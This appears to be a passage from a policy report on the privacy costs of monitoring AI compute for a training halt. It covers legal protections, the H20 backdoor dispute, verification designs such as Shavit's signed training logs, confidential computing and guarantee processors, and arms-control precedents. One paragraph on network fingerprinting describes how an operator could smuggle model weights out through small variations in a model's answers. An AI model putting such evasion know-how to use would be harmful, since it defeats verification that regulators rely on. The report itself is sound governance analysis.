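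Access to code and data would reveal almost everything else, including any medical records or private messages in the training set. The customer checks that Egan and Heim propose do not need such access. *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance* (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024) would also keep training data off limits, but it suggests that software on the chip could collect snapshots of a model's weights. The weights may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. A copy of them can also leak personal information, because language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

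Records reveal more when combined. Suppose a company known for image generators rents 32,000 H100s in January. Power readings match the pattern of training until the end of March, and in May some of the chips begin to handle steady traffic from addresses in Japan. Without seeing any code, an observer could infer that the company spent about $140 million training a model with around 10^26 operations and is launching it in Japan.

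Even without monitoring, a developer that releases a model may reveal which hardware it used. In November 2026, researchers found "fingerprints" of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026).

### Who gets to see the records

| Observer | What it would normally see | Main risk to the customer |
|---|---|---|
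| Compute provider | Identity, bills, traffic volumes, telemetry | The provider may sell competing AI services |
| Chip maker | Telemetry from providers that run its software | One supplier learns about much of the market |
| Outside auditor | Whatever its contract covers, for several clients | Leaks from one client to another |
| Home government | Required reports, and whatever else it can compel | Investigation, penalties, use for other purposes |
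| Foreign inspectors | Buildings, chip counts, their own measurements | Espionage, with little legal recourse |

Cloud providers already know a lot about their customers. SpaceX, for example, presumably knows how much of its hardware two competing developers, Anthropic and Google, are using. Customers accept this because contracts restrict what a provider may do with the information, and because a provider that abused it would lose business. But Sastry and colleagues point out that customers still want assurance that their provider is not stealing their intellectual property, and that protections that offer this assurance make monitoring harder.

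A chip maker's view of its customers used to end largely with the sale, but Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software extends it. According to Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale*, the software records a description of each machine and then measures it continually. Nvidia's guide to the code explains that the measurements cover the GPU, processor, disk and network, and that the software also monitors containers, the packages in which customers run their programs. The measurements go to a cloud service that Nvidia hosts, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform*. Nvidia says that the software collects only machine telemetry and state data and cannot change a machine's configuration, and customers can check the published source code. But machine data is still commercially useful, because a supplier that knew which neoclouds had idle chips would have an advantage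 in negotiating with them.

An auditor might see as much as the chip maker, but under a contract that forbids using the information for anything except the audit. Foreign inspectors would be the hardest to hold to such a limit. If one memorized the layout of a cluster and passed it to a company in their own country, the customer might never find out, and would have trouble suing if it did.

The same records can have more serious consequences for a customer when a government holds them. A provider uses an invoice to collect payment and can usually do no worse than close the account, while a government can open an investigation or impose sanctions. A government can also combine the invoice with tax, visa and intelligence files, and with invoices from every other provider, so a developer could no longer hide the size of a project by dividing it among several clouds. Catching such evasion is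 one purpose of the monitoring, but lawful customers also divide their work, often to avoid depending on one supplier. Customers who distrust a provider can also switch much more easily than those who distrust a government.

The reporting rule determines how much customer information reaches the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal covered little beyond the customer's identity and the existence of a large training run. Forwarding raw telemetry would give the regulator a second-by-second record of every chip. Forwarding every alert from a workload classifier could expose mostly innocent customers, because false alerts can easily outnumber true ones. If the provider's staff resolved the alerts first, the false ones would not reach the regulator.

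### Objections and replies

Companies worry most about theft. Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring could concentrate data in ways that attract bad actors, and that a leak could help foreign rivals as well as domestic competitors. In 2015, for example, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Supporters reply that a regulator can ask for very little information. If designers can make such methods secure, it might eventually receive only a single bit showing whether a job complied with the rules.

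Bernabei and colleagues add that leading AI companies have been more cooperative than privacy critics expect. Those companies signed the Biden administration's voluntary safety commitments, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify compute. However, these pledges come from large developers, not from the banks and drug companies that rent from the same clouds. Bernabei and colleagues still expect resistance to on-chip monitoring, even if it collects nothing private. They cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI get into a suspected terrorist's iPhone. The FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before a court ruled on whether the government could force Apple to help.

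A second fear is that governments will watch lawful research. A scientist who tests whether models can help with biological weapons has innocent reasons to run jobs that look suspicious, and might avoid the topic if each job led to questions from an official. Sastry and colleagues reply that regulators should leave small users alone. They estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips in 2022 and about one in 400,000 chips of any kind. They also calculated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, which no university lab could pay. This is a good defense of high thresholds, but it does not help a university under the draft halt treaty, whose limit is far lower.

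Governments may also use monitoring for new purposes. Egan and Heim present this as an advantage, calling customer checks a "flexible foundation" for other rules. Once providers know their large customers, the government could require those customers to meet cybersecurity standards or follow safe development practices to get compute. Bank monitoring expanded in a similar way when Congress greatly broadened the 1970 Bank Secrecy Act in 2001 to combat terrorist financing. Customers who accept monitoring for one purpose therefore cannot know how it will eventually be used, though many people would support the 2001 expansion, and a legislature that openly adds a purpose is not abusing its power. Sastry and colleagues recommend writing limits into the statute, including on what regulators can request and from whom, and adding internal inspectors and whistleblower protections. A later legislature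 could remove those limits, but it would have to do so publicly.

The gravest objection concerns authoritarian states. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that central control over compute could help those in power suppress dissent. For example, a government that knew which clusters ran an opposition newspaper's translation tools could order the provider to disconnect them. One reply is that such governments can already order domestic providers to hand over records, so an international agreement would add little to their powers at home. But if inspectors from every signatory could read ownership records, they might identify exiles who had founded AI companies in other countries. Restricting foreign inspectors to chip counts and measurements would avoid that danger, and a halt would not require them to know founders' home addresses.

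### Do location checks reveal less than firms already collect?

The CAIS Action Fund argues that the data companies already collect is "far more invasive" than anything the Chip Security Act would require. Chip operators track the power use and temperature of every GPU. The Fund argues that if this is acceptable for profit, it is reasonable to check that a chip is within a 50-mile radius for national security. The company would receive the result and tell the authorities only if it had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

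A location ping contains no information about models or training data, and a customer who already sends Nvidia telemetry reveals little more by confirming that its chips are in Malaysia. But an operator that monitors its own machines learns about itself, whereas a location check is meant to inform someone else. The bill as introduced would also let the Secretary of Commerce keep a record of each covered chip's location and current end user. If the Secretary used that power, the government would hold a list of lawful owners and users, whether or not anyone suspected diversion.

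The argument fails for workload data because it relies on location checks being less revealing than other data, and workload checks use that more revealing data. Providers already hold telemetry, so they would learn little new from a classifier, but that is no reason to send the telemetry to a regulator. A modest version of the argument still holds, because if the provider analyzed the data itself and reported only that a customer had crossed a threshold, the government would learn much less than the provider already knows.

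### What the law protects

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search. For decades this protection did not cover most records that companies held about their customers. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that people have no legitimate expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give to third parties (Reason, *The Supreme Court's Next Big Fourth Amendment Case*, 2026). Under this "third-party doctrine", police can get bank records and lists of dialed numbers without a warrant. A cloud provider's records of a customer's name, payments and chip-hours look similar to these.

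The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery in Virginia had Google search for phones that had been within 150 meters of the scene, and ended up with a two-hour record of one man's movements. In June the Court held that this was a Fourth Amendment search, because phone users do not share their location with Google in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see it. The Court kept the distinction between such data and bank records. It also compared location histories with emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers.

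On that reasoning, the Constitution would probably protect a customer's code and training data, but probably not invoices and ownership records. Telemetry is harder to classify. Customers generate it automatically, as phone users generate location records, but it describes machines. Central to the Court's concern about phones was that their location can reveal visits to a doctor or a political meeting, which a chip's position in a data center does not.

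Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* expects further litigation over "reverse" requests, in which the authorities ask a company to find every user who matches a description. Colorado's supreme court has held that police need a warrant to ask who searched for certain words, while Pennsylvania's has held that they do not. An order to report every customer above a compute threshold would work the same way. But a regulator would issue it under a statute, and the Supreme Court upheld banks' reporting duties in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). Congress would probably need to create such a duty explicitly, because the Stored Communications Act generally bars cloud companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government.

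Inspections face stricter limits. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Court required a warrant for workplace safety inspections if the owner refused entry, but inspectors could get one without evidence of a particular violation. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels could not first ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand. Courts make an exception for some closely regulated industries, such as mining, and might one day extend it to large data centers. For now, resident inspectors would need the operator's consent, a warrant or a well-drafted statute.

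Trade-secret law limits what officials may do with the information they collect. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without authorization, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold such information from the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so the government may owe compensation if it reveals data it promised to keep secret. These rules deter deliberate disclosure, but they do not stop the government from collecting secrets and offer little help if hackers or foreign inspectors take them.

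In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people, not companies. It covers the beneficial owners' names and addresses in a customer file, and any IP address that someone could link to a person, but not the number of chips a company rents. Anyone who collects personal data needs a legal basis, and generally may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. A legal duty counts as a basis only if it comes from EU or member-state law. To investigate its customers' owners under the US remote-access rule, the Scandinavian neocloud would therefore have to show that its own legitimate interests outweigh the owners' privacy, and it would need separate grounds to send their details to Washington. The EU's Court of Justice protected owners' privacy in 2022, when it struck down a rule that had opened registers of beneficial owners to the general public.

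Chip-hours and telemetry fall under the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025. It requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments accessing non-personal data held in the EU if that access would conflict with EU or national law. The neocloud's Swedish data center could therefore face an American demand for usage records that European law requires it to resist. The EU could remove the conflict by adopting its own monitoring law or signing an agreement, since the GDPR allows governments to restrict some privacy rights for national security. Until then, European providers would face legal risks under both American and European law.

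### China and the H20

Foreign buyers of American chips have been weighing these risks for some time. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors," or hidden means of access, in the H20, a chip sold in China. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, according to CTV News' *China summons Nvidia over backdoor safety risks in H20 chips*. The Trump administration had lifted its block on H20 sales about two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) connected the summons to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips.

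Nvidia answered the same day that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. But in August, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that officials had since discouraged Chinese companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work.

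Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that a built-in kill switch would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after selling the car. It also cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption device the US government introduced in 1993 that let officials read encrypted messages. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government abandoned it. Nvidia contrasted such built-in controls with optional monitoring software that the user controls.

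That contrast is less clear now that Nvidia plans to require foreign neoclouds to use Fleet Intelligence. Congressman Bill Foster also said in an interview that Nvidia representatives had told him privately that the tracking in the Chip Security Act was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). None of this contradicts what Nvidia told China, because software that reports a chip's location need not be able to control the chip. A foreign ministry may not be reassured by that distinction, especially after reports that American authorities hid trackers in shipments of AI chips (The Decoder, *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments*).

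The H20 dispute is imperfect evidence of how much buyers care about exposure. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security warning is a convenient way to encourage them. Smugglers have found plenty of Chinese customers for American hardware, so many users evidently think the computing power is worth the risk. Still, the advice was strictest for government work, where a genuine security concern would matter most. The suspicion also extends beyond China. Bernabei and colleagues report that France's AI Commission saw President Biden's executive order on AI as a way to reinforce American dominance by slowing development elsewhere.

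Governments preparing for a halt could truthfully tell foreign buyers that pings and customer checks involve no kill switch, but they could not say that about chips that need an operating license.

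## How far can technical design limit what is revealed?

To enforce a halt, the authorities need to know who is running each large computing job, how big it is and whether it is training a model. Most of the exposure customers fear comes from the other information that monitors collect along the way. Providers could reduce that exposure today by collecting, sharing and keeping less. Cryptography and special hardware could go further by letting a regulator check a claim without seeing the evidence behind it, but most of these methods are still in development.

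### Collecting and keeping less

A size threshold protects the most customers for the least money. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which providers would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the threshold, without looking at data or code. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer who has spent less than $2.8 million on H100s cannot have reached that level, even at 8-bit precision, so the provider would have nothing to report. But the threshold does not protect customers above it, who tend to have the most valuable secrets.

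In some cases, the provider can analyze the telemetry on site and send the regulator only an alert, but the regulator then has to trust the provider. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* suggests retrofitting data centers with power meters and network monitors that detect tampering and sign their own readings. The regulator could then rely on the readings, but they would not show what was happening inside the chip.

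An independent auditor could analyze the data instead. Baker and colleagues think a firm or state under inspection would more easily trust a third party not to steal its information. But a new body would take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. Rival states may also struggle to find an auditor they both trust.

Deleting records on schedule limits how much a thief can take. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping users' data for perhaps only days if monitors find no discrepancy. But regulators may want records kept for years, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in January 2024, and inspectors cannot re-check a training run once the developer has deleted its data. Customers also cannot reliably confirm that every copy is gone.

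### Signed logs of training

All these limits leave the regulator relying on somebody's word. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that would let inspectors check a developer's account of a training run afterwards, without reading its model or data. It would work as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware on each chip pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the operator's storage.
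2. The chip computes a hash of the copy, which is a short fingerprint that identifies the data without revealing it. The chip keeps the hash in protected memory, or signs it and sends it to a server that the regulator trusts.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, consisting of the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, confirm their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
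5. For each hash, the developer supplies the matching transcript, also in hashed form.
6. The two sides re-run samples of the training on computers that both trust, to check that the transcript really leads to those weights.

The method works because a model's weights depend on everything that happened during training. A developer who made up a more innocent training history would need to find data and settings that produce exactly the weights on the chip, which Shavit thinks is probably very difficult.

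Inspectors need to check surprisingly few chips. Simplified to a single round of inspections, Shavit's formula for the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot from a particular run is

q = (n / C) × (1 − e^(−f × t))

where n is the number of chips in the run, C is the number the operator owns, f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and t is the number of days covered. To find at least one such chip with probability p, inspectors must check s chips, where

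s ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

Suppose the provider that rented 32,000 H100s to the image-generation company for three months owns 100,000. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, about 30% of the provider's chips would hold a snapshot of the run from its last 30 days, so checking seven chips at random gives a 90% chance of finding at least one that does.

Shavit also estimated the effort needed to catch any run of about 10^25 operations anywhere in the world within 30 days of its end. If there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, 232 inspectors would have to check 232,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. At the $118 an hour used earlier, 232 inspectors would cost about $57 million a year.

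Taking the snapshots could cost a developer far more than the inspections. The chips in a training run work in step, so when one pauses, the others may have to wait. The image company's chips would take 3,200 snapshots a day. If each snapshot held up the whole run for a second, the company would lose 3.7% of its computing time, or about $5.2 million of its $140 million bill. Taking a tenth as many snapshots would cut the loss to about $520,000, but inspectors would need to check 27 chips instead of seven, which would add about $5,000 in inspection costs.

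The regulator would learn whether the run followed the agreed rules, which could cover total compute, the kinds of training data or the model's test scores. Some information would still leak. If chips sent each hash to a server as they made it, the server's owner could count the hashes and estimate the cluster's size. Keeping the hashes on the chips until an inspection would avoid this.

The regulator has to trust the chip maker's firmware, the registry of chips and its own ability to spot tampering. Shavit also accepts that some chips would need an exemption until the authorities can reliably tell AI training from work such as climate modeling. Many older chips lack the necessary security features.

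Ansari rates the method as still needing research and development. The hardest part is the re-running, because the same calculation can give slightly different results depending on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can exploit that tolerance. Baker and colleagues describe other tricks, such as joining records from separate runs and presenting them as one. They also list countermeasures, but these have had only limited testing.

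*AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a small working prototype that hashes and signs the records of a training job so that an outsider can check them for tampering. The prototype handles simple models for tables and images, which are far smaller than frontier models.

Zero-knowledge proofs would let a developer show mathematically that it performed a computation correctly, without revealing the private inputs or requiring anyone to re-run the work. The obstacle is the amount of computing they need. Baker and colleagues estimated that one system needed about 500,000 times as much computing as running the model, so proving one second of work would take almost six days. *OVIG* (2026), a paper on verifying training, still calls such systems costly and difficult to deploy for routine training of large models. The measurements in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), from November, cover running models,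 a light form of fine-tuning and small-scale training.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is a security feature of recent chips that hides code and data from everyone else with access to the machine, including its owner. A regulator could use it to test a model without seeing the model:

1. The developer and the regulator review the test program and agree on what it will output.
2. The developer encrypts its model, and the regulator encrypts its test questions.
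3. The chip proves by attestation that it is running the agreed program, and each side then gives it access to the encrypted data.
4. The chip runs the test in protected memory and signs the result.

According to Baker and colleagues, the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software.

The regulator learns only the agreed output. But an attacker may still be able to extract secrets by measuring the chip's power use and timing, and both sides have to trust the company that designed the chip. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of this and related features. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that the protection would withstand attacks by every state. It may be good enough for a regulator dealing with domestic companies, but the United States and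 China would probably want something stronger.

Because the H100 already has the feature, the main cost would be lost speed. Baker and colleagues listed the slowdown for a large training run among their questions for experts. Each 1% slowdown would cost the image company $1.4 million. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) also reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that GPU versions of the technology did not yet support jobs spread over several GPUs, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would.

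Confidential computing can also hinder monitoring. It is more commonly used to hide a customer's work from the cloud provider, and under most proposals the provider would do the monitoring. The provider would still see chip-hours, power use and traffic volume, so it could apply a size threshold. But it could not examine a suspicious job's code or data, even if a regulator ordered it to, and network monitors would record only encrypted traffic.

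Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys only to chips that the operator supervises, or leaving confidential computing off in normal operation. Leaving it off would remove the protection customers wanted. It might be better to require large customers to present a statement, signed by the chips, of how much computing their job has used, since that is what the provider has to report.

### Secure facilities

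Rivals who distrust each other's chips could run the checks in a building that both of them guard. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers. The developer's side controls everything that leaves, including people, data sent over cables, and radio signals, which may have to be blocked with metal shielding around the room. The computers can take in terabytes of models and data, but the only result released is a yes or no.

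A thousand yes-or-no answers would amount to 125 bytes, so nobody could steal a one-terabyte model this way. Well-chosen questions could still reveal a particular secret. Ten questions about training compute, for example, could narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the original range. The two sides would therefore need to agree on the questions in advance.

At 2025 prices, a secure cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million, not including the building and guards. It could re-run 1% of the image company's training in about a month. Baker and colleagues say that building such clusters still needs work.

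The evidence for these checks could come from a data center's own network cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a gateway that hashes the data entering and leaving a data center and sends the regulator only the hashes, while the operator keeps the original data. The regulator can later choose hashes at random and have the operator submit the matching data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work accounts for it. If the operator misreported one record in 1,000, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching it, regardless of the total amount of traffic.

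Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because passive splitters in the fiber let each watch what the other's equipment sends. The regulator could probably still infer how busy the data center was from the number of hashes. The larger weakness is that the operator could hide data in small random variations in an AI model's answers. In the worst case, the operator of a 200,000-GPU cluster could smuggle out a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. Making a model's calculations exactly repeatable would help prevent this, and Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does so with little loss of speed.

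The researchers have not built a demonstration device, but they expect one to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a smaller sum for parts. Their Python simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries about 2,500 times as much. Other companies' software already processes traffic at close to the required speeds, so closing this gap is probably more an engineering problem than a fundamental one.

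### Guarantee processors

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would build monitoring into the hardware. In Petrie and colleagues' design, each AI chip sits in a sealed enclosure with a second "guarantee processor", which can read all the data and instructions passing in and out. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, it wipes the keys that the processor uses to sign statements, and it could also be set to destroy the chip. The processors in a cluster would combine their records and could then certify that a model took fewer than a given number of operations without revealing the exact number.

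The processor can't detect what somebody will do with a result. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user plans to repair or exploit them.

Every government involved would have to trust the design and the factories, so Petrie and colleagues want the design to be open source and the supply chain jointly scrutinized. They acknowledge that the processor could be abused, because it could enforce rules as well as verify claims. For example, it might block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. They therefore propose requiring several major states to approve any rules. They also argue that a version without enforcement would give governments no new power to coerce anyone. A foreign buyer might still worry that a later update would add enforcement, much as China's regulator worried that someone could turn off the H20 remotely.

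FlexHEGs are also the least mature of the methods. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the processor must be fast enough for its calculations, resist attackers who get past the enclosure, and have a reliable clock. Ansari points out that no published work has measured how much performance a chip would lose if all its data had to pass through the processor.

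Petrie and colleagues think that reaching a very high standard of security could take several years. The UN board reports that experts' estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". That range is too wide for any government to plan on having such hardware. Research funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEGs in 2024, about the price of 130 H100s.

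### One training run under three designs

The image company's run shows how much the design matters. The example assumes a reporting threshold of 10^25 operations, the EU's figure, which is a tenth of the run's total. The signed log uses the lower snapshot rate, and inspectors re-run 1% of the training.

| | Raw telemetry | Threshold alert | Signed log with sampled checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | 2.3 trillion readings, about 9 terabytes | The customer's name and the date it crossed the threshold | Hashes from 27 chips, and a yes or no on each agreed rule |
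| What it can work out | Start, pauses, end, size of the cluster, and probably the general type of model | That the customer has used at least 10^25 operations | Whether the run followed the rules |
| What happens if the provider lies | The regulator may notice, if the readings are genuine | The regulator does not find out | Inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a chip from the run |
| Extra cost | About $180 a month for storage, plus analysts | A few hours of staff time | About $1.9 million, or 1.4% of the company's bill |
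| Readiness | Available now | Available now | Needs more research |

Even an alert can reveal more than its designers intend. The company would cross 10^25 operations on about the tenth day. If the provider sent a second alert at 10^26, about 82 days later, the regulator could divide the extra operations by the time between the alerts and estimate that the company was using about 32,000 H100s. Reporting only the quarter in which a customer crossed each threshold would hide the number of chips.

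The signed log lets the regulator verify the most while reading very little. The regulator could confirm, for instance, that the training data contained no code for cyberattacks, which neither telemetry nor an alert would show. But the company would have to preserve its data and settings for the inspectors, and those files would tempt thieves.

### What privacy costs in money and time

The threshold alert is private and cheap, but it gives the regulator no proof. Providing proof while protecting customers' secrets costs money and takes years. A government that trusts its domestic providers could manage with alerts and occasional audits, but one that suspects a rival of hiding a training run would have to choose between intrusive inspections now and more private methods later.

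Baker and colleagues examined this whole range of methods in a July 2025 study covering work that uses thousands of AI chips for several months. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. They found that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence.

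They are much more confident in some layers than in others. They outline a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start with relatively little preparation. These methods benefit from the large number of people who work on AI projects (OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4), and the two sides could limit what staff may disclose. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because a determined government could restrict a secret project to a few loyal people.

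Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough of the world's chips. If work started now, they would come into wide use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Insecure chips could be replaced early, but Baker and colleagues put the price of replacing 4 million H100s at $120 billion.

Waiting for owners to replace their chips in the normal course of business would be much cheaper. If world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, today's chips will make up less than 1% of it in four years. They would still matter for a halt, though, because a developer could use them for very large training runs.

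## Did the burden of inspection block earlier arms-control agreements?

Until better hardware is ready, rival governments would have to check on each other through declarations, inspectors and secrecy rules, which arms-control treaties have relied on for decades. The record of four agreements, on chemical weapons, biological weapons, nuclear material and nuclear tests, does not consistently fit the idea that the cost of inspection and the exposure of secrets usually decide a treaty's fate. If they did, states should have turned down the treaties that inspect private firms most heavily.

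### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 member states, is the closest precedent for monitoring AI chips, because private firms make most of the chemicals it covers and sell them for ordinary uses. A plant's duties depend on how close its chemicals are to being weapons. The table combines thresholds from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's 1997 hearing, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, with paperwork estimates from the US Commerce Department's 2025 *Supporting Statement for Chemical Weapons Convention Declaration and Report Handbook and Forms*.

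| Category | Example | Usual threshold | Hours per declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 grams | 10.6 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in ballpoint ink and mustard gas | 1 ton | 11.9 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosphorus trichloride, used in insecticides and sarin | 30 tons | 2.5 |
| Other organic chemicals | Acetone, used in nail polish remover | 200 tons | 5.3 |

In 1997 officials expected about 2,000 American sites to file declarations. For more than 90% of them, the declaration would be a three-page form giving the plant's location and approximate output. Only about 200 sites would also have to admit inspectors from the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, who check the declarations. A member state that suspects cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or not.

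The Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the recent rules on AI chips, also collects these declarations and hosts the inspectors. In 2025 it estimated that 675 declarations and other filings and 21 inspections together take American firms 15,815 hours a year and cost them about $894,000. Inspections account for three-quarters of the hours. The Bureau estimates that each one takes 577 hours and costs about $32,600, but it based that estimate at least partly on mock inspections held before the program began. Firms that hosted real inspections reported an average cost of $11,928. The Bureau invited public comments on these duties in March 2025 and received none.

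Costs varied more at the start. Brock (2000) found in *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections* that the first seven American firms to host inspectors spent between $6,000 and $107,000 each. One firm included the business it lost by suspending production for safety reasons, and two had hired outside lawyers. The Commerce Department had predicted that a typical inspection would cost about $54,000, according to testimony in the House Committee on Government Reform's *The Biological Weapon Convention* (2001).

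The earlier estimate that a week-long visit would cost a data-center operator $9,440 is close to what chemical firms report. But that estimate left out the cost of a government host team, on which the Bureau spends $24,731 per inspection. With such a team, four visits a year by foreign inspectors would cost about $229,000 per site instead of $130,000.

Chemical firms worried more about trade secrets than about paperwork. The treaty lets them hide confidential information if they can still demonstrate compliance. Brock describes a company that moved unrelated barrels into a storeroom and another that covered the labels on its pipes. Some gave inspectors summary sheets instead of raw production data, which would have revealed too much. Federal staff escort the inspectors at all times, and an FBI official is on site for counterintelligence. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that expire five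 years after they leave the job. The United States can reject individual inspectors and has barred Cubans and Iranians.

All seven firms told Brock that they had protected their secrets, and the Pentagon knew of no leak from about 270 inspections and other on-site activities at its own facilities. These reports are encouraging, but a victim might not notice a theft. Kathleen Bailey, a weapons expert at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, warned the Senate in 1997 that an inspector could secretly collect a sample by wiping a surface with a handkerchief.

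### Why the chemical industry said yes

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented nearly 200 companies, urged the Senate to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its president, Frederick Webber, called ratification the right thing to do and said the benefits far outweighed the costs. The association had worked on the treaty for almost 20 years. It had helped write the inspection rules and tested them in practice, and by 1997 its members knew roughly what the treaty would require of them.

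They also had sales to protect. The treaty restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, warned that these restrictions could cost American companies hundreds of millions of dollars in sales if the United States did not join. That is hundreds of times the yearly burden the Bureau now estimates. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed ratification, suggested that the association backed the treaty because it hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber was outraged by such suggestions and pointed to the industry's long support for strict export controls.

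Opponents argued that the association did not speak for small firms. Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the hearing, said the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses. He quoted Donald Rumsfeld's argument that regulation protects large companies from smaller competitors because large companies cope better with bureaucracy. Webber replied that a third of the association's members had sales below $100 million. The thresholds also spared most small firms, since few of them make 200 tons of a chemical in a year.

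The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 on April 24, 1997 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997). Congress did not pass the law needed to implement it until October 1998. The Commerce Department issued its regulations at the end of 1999, and inspectors first entered an American commercial plant in May 2000. American industry and the Senate accepted short, infrequent routine inspections, but Congress included provisions that could block a challenge inspection, the most intrusive kind, to protect national security and commercial secrets. Supporters feared that other countries would copy these provisions and weaken the treaty, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002).

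### The biological weapons protocol

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add inspections. The final draft would have required governments to declare the facilities most relevant to the treaty. Inspectors would have visited some of these at random, made further visits to clarify declarations, and investigated alleged violations.

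On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft Biological Weapons Protocol and said that no changes would make it acceptable. His speech, published in International Information Programs' *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), mainly argued that inspections would be ineffective. He said that almost any sizeable biological facility could make weapons, so the United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, and perhaps tens of thousands. Inspectors could visit only a few such sites, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. Mahley added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have produced useful, accurate or complete information.

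Mahley also said that the protocol would endanger American biodefense research and commercial secrets, and he objected to other countries' demands to loosen export controls. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) counts seven main sections in the speech. None of them was about the financial cost of compliance.

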